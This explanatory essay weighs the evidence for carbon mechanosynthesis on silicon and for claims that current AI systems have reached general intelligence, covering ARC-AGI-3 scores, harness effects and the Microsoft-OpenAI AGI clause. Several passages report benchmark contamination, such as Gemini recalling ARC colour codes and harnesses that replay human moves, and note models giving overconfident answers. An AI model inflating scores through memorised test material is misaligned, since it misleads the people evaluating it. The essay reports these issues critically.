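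The best check came from a different experiment, reported in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026). The team let acetylene, a gas whose molecules consist of two carbon and two hydrogen atoms, stick to bare silicon, then fired electrons at single molecules from an ordinary metal tip. In six cases a molecule turned into something new. Further pulses switched the new features among three forms but never turned them back into acetylene, as would be expected if the hydrogen had gone for good and two carbon atoms remained. One of the three forms bridges a trough, as the mechanically placed unit does. Allis explains in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, a page of news about his work on his website Somewhereville, that a second method gives more confidence when it can go wrong in different ways from the first.

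Both methods rely on simulated images, which are a possible source of error. MacLean and colleagues disclose the choices they made in their simulations. They used a version of the theory that put the electrons' energies closer to the voltages in the experiment, and they adjusted for the remaining difference by hand. For three of the features, they showed the electronic state that looked more like the photograph, although their calculations put another state slightly lower in energy. One form of acetylene still matched poorly. These choices are ordinary in the field, but each increases the chance that the simulation will match the photograph.

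The chemistry of acetylene makes up for this in the case of the two-carbon unit, but the four-carbon chain has no such second source of evidence. Cowie and colleagues identify the chain from the change in the tool, the simulated image, and calculations that put its energy more than 2 electronvolts below that of the alternatives they considered. The simulated image has a dark line that the real one lacks, which they attribute to limited resolution. They are probably right about the chain, but the evidence is weaker than for the two-carbon unit. Another laboratory could test the identification with an atomic force microscope, which IBM researchers used in 2009 to image the bonds inside a single molecule.

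### The same tool on bare silicon

The high success rates depended on more than the tool, which did much worse on silicon without its hydrogen. Blue, Morin and colleagues reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (June 2026) that it left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, about 54 per cent. In many of the others it pulled a silicon atom out of the surface. When it did leave the carbon, the two atoms could settle in any of three positions. The researchers could aim at a particular arrangement for only about five steps in a row before the result became a matter of chance, and they describe some of their structures as products they came across rather than planned.

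The hydrogen made the difference because it caps the surface, leaving the carbon almost nowhere to bond except at the two open bonds that the operator has just made. Cowie and colleagues attribute at most one of their 351 outcomes to a silicon atom coming out.

Calculation did not predict these results very well. When the tool withdraws, the weaker of the carbon's bonds to germanium and silicon should break. Blue and colleagues calculated 5.213 electronvolts for the germanium bond and 5.184 for the silicon bond, which has to hold if the carbon is to stay on the silicon. The difference is about half a per cent. Cowie and colleagues also found the silicon bond slightly weaker. Nobody could have concluded from those figures alone that the germanium bond would break more than nine times in ten on the capped surface. Drexler's method would rightly have rejected such a narrow margin, and would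 therefore have rejected a reaction that works, so critics had good reason to ask for an experiment.

The next design worked better. Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would only remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the two-carbon end more firmly (5.488 electronvolts). The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and never left any carbon behind. They credit the change of a single atom, but they had also shortened the tool's legs, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the atom's effect. Success in all 100 attempts is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 96 per cent, by the statistical method the researchers use elsewhere.

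With this tool, the researchers removed about ten silicon atoms in the shape of an L. One attempt dislodged two atoms and left the second loose on the surface. They saw it in the next image and removed it with another tool. Any longer project will depend on such repairs.

### Multiplying the yields

Each rate in the table of yields starts from a site where the earlier steps have already worked, so multiplying the rates gives the chance of getting through the whole sequence without a mistake:

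0.934 × 0.973 × 0.918 × 0.844 ≈ 0.70

An attempt that starts from a prepared site should therefore complete the eight-carbon pattern about 70 per cent of the time, if success at one step doesn't affect the odds at the next. The last rate comes from only 32 attempts, and its uncertainty alone could put the answer anywhere between about 57 and 78 per cent. The figures also leave out preparing sites and finding tools that stand upright, both of which can fail.

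Seventy per cent is very good for a new kind of chemistry. It does not go far in manufacturing. If every step succeeds 93.4 per cent of the time, the chance of completing *n* steps in a row is 0.934ⁿ:

| Steps in a row | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| 4 | 76% |
| 9 | 54% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 3% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

So the nine-unit X is about as large a pattern as one could expect to complete on a first try. For a million steps to have an even chance of all succeeding, the error rate *p* must satisfy (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = ½, which gives one error in about 1.4 million steps. The present error rate is about one in 15 per unit, nearly 100,000 times too high. A million steps that each added two carbon atoms would make a speck of diamond about 22 nanometres across.

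The operator inspects the site after each attempt, so failures can be noticed and sometimes repaired. If nine in ten could be repaired, the effective error rate would fall to 0.66 per cent, and the chance of having no uncorrected errors would stay above 50 per cent for about 100 steps instead of ten. A million steps would still require repairs that almost never fail. Some mistakes may be hard to undo at all, such as a carbon atom bonded firmly in the wrong place. The company has published an example of removing a stray silicon atom, and publishing one of removing stray carbon would strengthen its case considerably.

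Assuming that the steps are independent probably makes the method look more reliable than it is. The lowest of the four rates came from the most crowded site, where a finished chain stood beside the tool's target. An unfinished block of diamond would be more crowded still. If crowding lowered the rate from 92 to 84 per cent, larger structures will be worse than the table suggests unless the designers find ways to protect neighbouring atoms. Hydrogen caps might do that, but they would add steps to every placement.

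### From a chain to a diamond part

Calculations had left open for decades whether a tool of known structure could carry carbon to a chosen place and bond it there by motion alone. The experiments show that it can, first to silicon and then to more carbon, and that it can usually do so again. If other laboratories confirm this, the results will refute the claim that positional chemistry is impossible outside water.

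No one has yet built a diamondoid part. Each atom in the four-carbon chain has two neighbours, not four as in diamond. The chain also lies on a ready-made crystal, whereas a diamondoid part would have to be free-standing. In its papers, the company describes three-dimensional carbon structures as something the method could lead to. The four-carbon chain took two transfers to the same spot, and the next useful result would be a ring or a branched structure.

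Temperature is another obstacle. All the carbon placement was done at 4 kelvin, and the silicon removal at no more than 77. According to the formula for tip wobble, a given tool would shake nearly nine times as far at room temperature as at 4 kelvin. Loose atoms and half-finished structures that stay still in the cold might also rearrange themselves. Sugimoto's exchange of atoms worked at room temperature, so mechanical chemistry does not always require cooling. But those atoms were held in place by a full surrounding layer, which a two-carbon unit standing on end lacks.

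Each molecule used as a tool delivers only one load. For the next transfer, the operator has to find another upright molecule among those scattered on the sample, strip its iodine and line it up. This is practical for nine units, but a factory that used up a tool for every two atoms would need a way to make or reload tools as fast as it used them. The microscope is an ordinary laboratory instrument that fills a good part of a room, and the operators in these experiments did not use it to build a machine, let alone one that can build another.

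Another group, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, has made progress on speed by putting an STM under the control of software that learns from its own attempts. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which reprints an announcement by the United States Department of Energy, describes how one program finds the molecules on a copper surface and another chooses the current, voltage and speed with which to push them. The second program gets a higher score the closer a molecule comes to its target. In 25 hours the system arranged 37 molecules in a honeycomb pattern. Measurements of the electrons in the copper then showed a feature characteristic of graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms, as the designers had intended.

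This resembles the 1990 xenon experiment more than it resembles the Ottawa work, because the tip slid complete molecules around without building any covalent structure out of them. Placing 37 molecules took about 900 moves, or some 24 each. According to one part of the announcement, the system ran without a human operator, but according to another, someone still occasionally had to repair the tip. The Ottawa company could still use this kind of automation, because its procedure consists of many small approaches with an image after each.

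Automation at this pace would not be enough. A single move at Oak Ridge takes roughly a minute. A machine that placed two carbon atoms every minute, without stopping or making a mistake, would need about 167 years to build the 100-nanometre diamond cube described earlier. Drexler's figure of a million operations per second is 60 million times as fast as one move per minute. Many tools working in parallel would help, and a silicon chip could in principle hold many pyramids, but each would need its own fine control.

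### Reception and review

Coverage from outside the company has mostly been favourable and fairly careful. Future Timeline (2026), a website about future technology, called the work a substantial advance on methods in which molecules land and react at random. The engineering site Hackaday noted that the paper was a preprint and judged the work a step towards molecular assemblers, which it did not think existed yet.

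The longest outside assessment, Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, comes from a publication with a stake in the answer. People who pay to have their bodies frozen after death hope that some future technology will repair the damage, and molecular machines are the usual candidate. *Mechanosynthesis* argues that the experiments substantially support Drexler in his argument with Smalley, and that fat and sticky fingers have turned out, "in these limited systems", to be problems of design. It is also more rigorous than one might expect about what is missing. It notes that the longest carbon structure has four atoms, that the tools change in use, and that a 90 per cent success rate is far too low for thousands of operations unless errors can be found and fixed. It asks whether anybody can reload the tools, run the process in parallel and replicate it independently.

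Allis goes further in the biography on his website, which says that in 2026 the company reported the first additive and subtractive mechanosynthesis and so resolved a feasibility debate of more than three decades. Oyabu's group removed and replaced silicon atoms by force alone in 2003, so the company can claim to be first only if mechanosynthesis requires a tool of known structure. That requirement is sensible, and Moriarty had insisted on it, but it should be stated. The work also resolves only part of the debate, because it answers Smalley but not Jones, whose doubts were about working machines rather than single reactions. Allis himself seems undecided. On the same page he describes a book chapter in which he limits himself to products with no moving parts, and he jokes that this may annoy "parties on both sides of the feasibility debate".

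Blue, Ahmed and colleagues at the company also claim in a conference abstract, *Mechanosynthetic, atom-by-atom fabrication based on inverted-mode scanning tunneling microscopy and molecular tools*, that no other known method can achieve these interactions. That may be true of the control over position, but the two-carbon structures also form when electrons strike acetylene, as the company's own experiment with the gas showed.

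All these papers first appeared as preprints. When Thanabalasingam (2026) presented the method to Canadian physicists in June 2026, in *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, the programme still listed the December 2025 paper as submitted for peer review. Blue and colleagues say they used Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant, to simulate reviewers' comments before finishing their text. This may have improved the writing, but it does not replace review by a surface chemist with a rival theory.

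By the standards that settled earlier disputes, the work is weak on outside measurement and independent replication. Everyone who wrote the carbon and silicon papers works or has worked for the company, which wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has applied for patents on parts of the work. The Canadian government helped pay for the research. Blue and colleagues say that the data are not public because they are part of the company's intellectual property, but that academics may ask for them. None of this suggests that the results are wrong. The papers report failures alongside success rates and describe the procedure in enough detail for specialists to criticise it.

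They may also be detailed enough for specialists to copy. The company's chemists have published a synthesis for this family of tool molecules, the silicon surface is one of the most thoroughly studied in physics, and several university laboratories have microscopes that run at 4 kelvin. A group that made its own silicon chips and molecules could try to build the structure in the first row of the table, two carbon atoms across one trough. If the true success rate is 93 per cent, the group should see about 28 successes in 30 attempts.

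## Whether present AI systems demonstrate general intelligence

Anyone with an internet connection can test a present AI system, whereas nobody has a nanofactory to test. People who accept the same test scores still disagree about whether they show general intelligence. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions of AGI that set very different standards.

### What each definition would count as success

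OpenAI published a charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces how the company has used the term since. An assessor applying the definition would have to list the kinds of paid work, value each one, and compare the system with the people who do it. The system must also be autonomous, so one that writes better contracts than a lawyer, but only when a lawyer checks every paragraph, would not meet the definition.

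In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale from level 0, no AI, to level 5, a system that outperforms everyone. A level 4 system does at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to the summary in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). Morris's team rated performance separately from breadth. They put AlphaGo at level 4 for Go alone and found that no general system had reached that level. They rated ChatGPT level 1 among general systems, roughly equal to an unskilled adult.

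The scale ignores how a system does its tasks and whether it is conscious. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains that the scale also doesn't require a system to be in use, since the law or safety concerns might prevent that. According to the same survey, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale treats breadth as either narrow or general, and they propose five levels instead. Their objection matters because present systems can do many things but still fail at others that people find easy.

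*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper divides intelligence into ten abilities, following the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI.

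| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing what it learned, so it is more like a new employee who forgets the previous day's instructions every morning than an adult who is 57 per cent as clever as others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which proposes a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits this definition for using a list of abilities that psychologists had already fixed, which makes it hard to drop an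 inconvenient one unnoticed. But AI researchers still chose how to adapt and weight the tests, and the definition does not require a system to apply its skills in unfamiliar conditions.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, offers a definition centered on unfamiliar conditions. It measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than by the skills it already has. On this view, an AGI could learn anything a person can, and as efficiently. A system might do most office work well but need a million practice games to learn a card game that people pick up in ten minutes. Such a system would fail Chollet's test, though it might meet the definition in OpenAI's charter and reach a high level on Morris's scale.

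### A game without instructions

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds puzzles to test his idea. Its third set, released in March 2026, consists of small video games. As the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes them, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by trying things, then apply the discoveries over several levels that combine them in harder ways.

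The designers left words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" out of the games. A player can rely only on very basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can block one another. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers also checked that nobody could win the later levels by luck, using simulated players that pressed keys at random for up to a million moves.

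The foundation tried out 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game once, and the foundation considered it for use only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation states that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that each game met this threshold, not that a typical person finishes all of them.

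A system's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs:

*S* = (*h* / *a*)²

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is roughly the median number taken by the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as *h* scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The foundation caps the ratio slightly above 1, so one very good level can't make up for several bad ones. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

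The best score at release was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people typically need. A model that finished every level just inside that limit would still score about 4 per cent, so Opus 4.6 must have failed to finish most of the levels, rather than just finishing them slowly.

### From half a per cent to 99.9

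Newer models did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7. By the end of July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent and Claude Opus 5 30.16 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports that OpenAI's new flagship model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

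A harness is the software around a model during a test. A language model has no memory of its own between moves, so the harness determines what it sees each time. The foundation's standard harness lets the model leave itself visible notes but discards the private reasoning behind each move. It also drops the oldest part of the record once the text grows too long. The second harness, which the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory-management features to keep the private reasoning and summarise a long record instead of cutting off the beginning.

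OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by two OpenAI researchers, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the standard harness. When the model could keep its reasoning and summaries, it scored 38.3 per cent and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but the foundation's own tests of Astra then showed a similar effect at every setting for how long the model reasons.

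| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Oddly, in the standard harness it did twice as well with no effort as with low effort. This may be because a model that doesn't reason privately puts more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

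Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The fair comparison is on the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8, still an eightfold rise between models released a few months apart.

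In March the foundation had refused to use any special harness for official scores, because engineers can build their own knowledge of the games into one. It cited a Duke University harness that raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at zero on another. The Provider Adapter instead preserves what the model has worked out for itself, and OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT. The people in San Francisco also remembered their own thoughts from one move to the next. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use, while the 62.7 per cent score is better for comparing it with other companies' models. The foundation now publishes both scores.

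Other claims about harnesses deserve more suspicion. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the software team's own harness. The foundation has released a harness that scores 100 per cent on all the public games by replaying human moves, so a high score means little unless outsiders have checked it on games the engineers never saw.

### Why ARC Prize did not call it AGI

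Astra did better than people on the foundation's main measure. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted the foundation's expectation, less than six months old, that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra learned from fewer moves than people did, but it cost more. Its maximum-effort run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 private games in the test. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. Excluding those bonuses, Astra cost roughly 25 times as much per game.

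The people who finished a level were also a select group. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, because many people got stuck. The private games are harder, so Astra's 62.7 per cent with the standard harness is probably above the average person's score too, although nobody has published that comparison.

The foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, called Astra the best model it had ever tested, in a statement printed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The foundation nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI, and said it had warned at the launch of the games that a near-perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same result, which is true of little in ordinary life. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, said that the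 games measure one specific part of AGI, and that there will probably never be a single test for something that is supposed to be general.

This is a reasonable position, but it makes the test one-sided. A score below 1 per cent was good evidence that a system was not an AGI by Chollet's definition, because people could learn simple things that it could not. A score of 99.9 per cent removes that evidence without showing that the system can learn everything else. On several standards, Astra's result compares well with the evidence for disputed technologies of the past. The foundation stated the threshold beforehand and took the measurements itself, and the effect was far larger than any plausible error. The result falls short on the most important standard, because the dispute is about breadth and the test consists entirely of small games on a grid.

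### The argument that AGI has arrived

Seven months before Astra, four academics argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), that AGI already existed. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and said that people apply it unfairly to machines. No individual knows everything, and most never make a great discovery, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. We judge other people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and the four academics saw no good reason to judge machines differently.

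Chen and colleagues sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an account for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation and literacy. In a Turing test run at the university's San Diego campus in 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 to be the human 73 per cent of the time. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in mathematical olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that this was more than anyone demands of a person.

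Philosophers found weak points within hours. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but dismiss the need for a body as a bias in favour of humans when critics mention tasks that require one. Chen and colleagues cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose paralysis did not make him less intelligent. His case is a good reason to think intelligence doesn't require movement, but it doesn't help a system meet a definition that covers almost everything people do with their minds, including guiding their hands. Companies are working on this gap. When Google released Gemini 4 Argon widely on 13 October 2026, it claimed a score of 87 per cent on a test of reasoning about the physical world, according to Financial Express' *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), but such reasoning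 is still far from being able to carry out physical tasks.

Another commenter, the philosopher Tim Maudlin, objected to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. A large enough table of questions and answers could supply the replies in any typed conversation, and nobody would think the table intelligent. He argued that how a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence, and that we can infer intelligence more safely from a person's behaviour because we know people are built much as we are. Like Searle's Chinese room, this argument leaves open whether a system does everything the usual definition of AGI requires. It is also a good reason to test systems on new problems, since a table can't contain the solution to a game its makers have never seen. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 were meant to be unseen in this way.

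The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. A ten-year-old has general intelligence but can't outperform adults at most paid work. One could consistently hold that present models are generally intelligent, as children are, and that OpenAI has not yet built AGI as its charter defines it. Chen and colleagues grant that language models don't set their own goals, and compare them with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Such an oracle would not be "highly autonomous", as the charter's definition requires.

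### The case against

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, replied to the *Nature* comment in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, and that later writers weakened it to mean good test scores or economic value. Their history is incomplete, because Gubrud's 1997 definition, which refers to industrial and military operations, is closer to the one in OpenAI's charter than to theirs.

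Their better argument is that two systems can give the same answer for different reasons, and that this difference will later show in their behaviour. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave firm answers even when the material included a warning that it was uncertain. Because this is a difference in behaviour as well as in mechanism, defenders of the models can't dismiss it as prejudice about what happens inside a machine. Developers can also try to fix it, and testers can check whether they have succeeded.

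The economic evidence in the same article is weaker. It cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. This is a forecast that depends on how quickly companies change the way they work as well as on what AI can do. The article also states that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but it appeared before Astra worked through games that require them.

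Marcus has partly adjusted his view. A post by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, quotes his first reaction to Astra, which was that several reports suggest "a genuine advance". The foundation had found that Astra used a compact shorthand to keep track of each game's coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. Marcus had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit models of this kind, and he felt vindicated, but he did not accept that AGI had arrived. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, announced on 6 September that it had, Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester, which reports the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, agrees that Huang never defined the term.

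Yann LeCun disagrees with both sides because he denies that even people are generally intelligent, a view that Chen and colleagues mention and set aside. He has also long argued that a system trained mainly on text will not acquire a young child's understanding of the physical world. This is a serious objection even if AGI only has to match people, and neither a coloured-grid puzzle nor a mathematics paper tests that understanding.

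### Hard problems and open questions

Some of the advocates' best evidence comes from mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of unpublished problems written by mathematicians for the research group Epoch AI. The problems in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take a specialist days to solve. When the tier appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra had solved 98 per cent, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguished the best models from one another.

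Two months earlier, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had reported a very different result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave AI agents the central question of each paper, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents could not look up the answers, because nobody had published them. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the papers graded the agents' work and rejected both results.

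Two papers are a very small sample. The authors may also have preferred an answer that resembled their own, and the agents ran on models older than Astra. Even so, the contrast with FrontierMath fits the ARC Prize Foundation's argument in March that present models can automate work in a field if they have absorbed enough knowledge of it and its answers can be checked exactly. A FrontierMath problem has a definite answer that a computer can verify, whereas AI research requires judging which experiments are worth running and whether their results mean anything, which can't be checked against an answer key.

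Present AI systems do not seem limited to problems that people have already solved. OpenAI states that GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that mathematicians had posed in the 1970s. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had played down earlier successes with open problems, arguing that some were obscure, but this one is well known, and other mathematicians can check its solution line by line. The evidence therefore favours the advocates on problems with checkable answers and the critics on other problems, and most definitions of AGI require both kinds of work.

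### How a test can mislead

A model trained on a test's answers can score well without much intelligence. Companies train their models on enormous amounts of internet text, which may include the test itself. The ARC Prize Foundation found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the earlier ARC puzzles, which use grids of coloured squares. The foundation gives models the grids as numbers and does not mention colours, but Gemini's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the correct colour code for those puzzles. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

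Keeping the test secret does not fully solve this. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train on the verified solutions. After enough practice, the secret puzzles are hardly new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened to its first two sets, whether or not anyone intended it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best score of only 3.0 per cent on the second set in May 2025 and treats anything below 5 per cent as noise. Scores then rose quickly.

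For the third set, the foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the 25 public ones. Testing a commercial model still carries some risk of exposing private games, because the foundation has to send them through the maker's own computers. It therefore uses a "semi-private" set of 55 games for these tests and keeps another 55 under tighter control. All of Astra's official scores come from the semi-private set. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on those games, but a good score on the other 55 would rule that out much more firmly.

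Tests can also contain mistakes. SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair 500 real faults in published software, using automatic checks on each repair. For two years developers used it to advertise their models' programming skill. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 per cent of these, about 82 tasks or a sixth of the whole set, had checks that rejected correct repairs. OpenAI also found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data. These faults compound each other, because a model could fail a flawed task with correct code but pass it by reproducing the expected code from training. Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems and issued a corrected version in June 2026, before Astra's score.

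Mistakes like these can make a model look worse or better than it is, and neither side benefits consistently. Moving the threshold is harder to excuse, and both sides have done it. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) records Marcus's 2022 proposal that, to count as AGI, a single system would have to succeed at three of five tasks, one of which was making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. He later co-wrote the ten-part definition with Hendrycks, and Forrester complains that he has since switched to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

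Changing a test is sometimes right, as with SWE-bench, but it is evasive to use the new test to deny what was achieved on the old one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* asks whether anyone could narrow a definition after seeing a system's results without openly declaring the change. The ARC Prize Foundation does fairly well on this criterion. It wrote in March that the gap between AI and people is "definitionally a moving target" and that its test would need new versions, and in September it acknowledged that Astra had met the standard. But if a harder test always follows, the series can never show that AGI has arrived, and a verdict has to come from other evidence.

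### A contract that needed a verdict

For several years, Microsoft and OpenAI needed a way to decide whether AGI had been achieved. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's rights would stop at AGI. Nothing in OpenAI's charter, including the phrase "economically valuable work", specified how to determine when that point had been reached. In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a later agreement between the companies contained a more concrete test. According to documents it had seen, AGI would be achieved when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

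An accountant could apply that test, but it measures earnings rather than general intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a very good system for writing advertisements, or build a machine as capable as any person and lose money on it. The companies changed the procedure in October 2025, so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have built an AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not name the experts or give the definition they would use.

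The arrangement lasted six months in that form. On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or the research methods, so part of the clause may remain in the contract. But by September, when OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was boasting about Astra's score, the company's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on whether anyone called Astra an AGI.

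## What scientific bodies and surveys of researchers have concluded

Critics of both technologies say that hardly anyone but enthusiasts believes in them. One way to check this is to see who else has examined the claims. Official bodies in the United States and Britain looked at molecular manufacturing several times between 1990 and 2006. The nearest equivalents for AGI are surveys of AI researchers' expectations.

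### Early assessments of molecular manufacturing

In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, began a study of miniaturisation. *Rage against Self-replicating Machines* (Granqvist and Laurila, 2011), a history of how American nanotechnology became a scientific field, reports that the office invited fifteen people to a workshop and that two of them, including Drexler, represented the molecular approach. In 1992 Drexler told a congressional hearing chaired by Al Gore that molecular manufacturing could replace dirty industries with clean ones, but neither the workshop nor the hearing tested his chemistry.

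In *The Potential of Nanotechnology for Molecular Manufacturing*, a RAND Corporation report, Nelson and Shipbaugh (1995) found that scientists and policymakers disagreed about whether molecular manufacturing could become viable in the foreseeable future. They thought the field was too immature for a credible road map and needed much more basic and applied research before anyone could judge its long-term prospects realistically. They recommended a careful, objective assessment of feasibility, partly so that a foreign country could not take the United States by surprise.

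In Britain, public alarm about "grey goo", a swarm of self-copying robots that consumes the living world, helped put nanotechnology on the political agenda. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a joint report by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, treated loose nanoparticles as the more urgent worry. The two academies said they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-copying machines were possible, and no interest from mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. This finding concerned what scientists had published and wanted to do, and the academies did not set out to check the calculations in the book where Drexler had made his fullest technical case.

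### A late change to the question

The American government came close to ordering the assessment that RAND had recommended. In 2003 Congress was considering a bill to increase spending on nanotechnology, and one version called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", with a timeline and a research agenda if possible. The final version called instead for a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which random motion brings parts together and they stick where they fit, as water molecules do in an ice crystal. An opinion article in The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, complained that the change made the study useless because chemists already knew that self-assembly worked.

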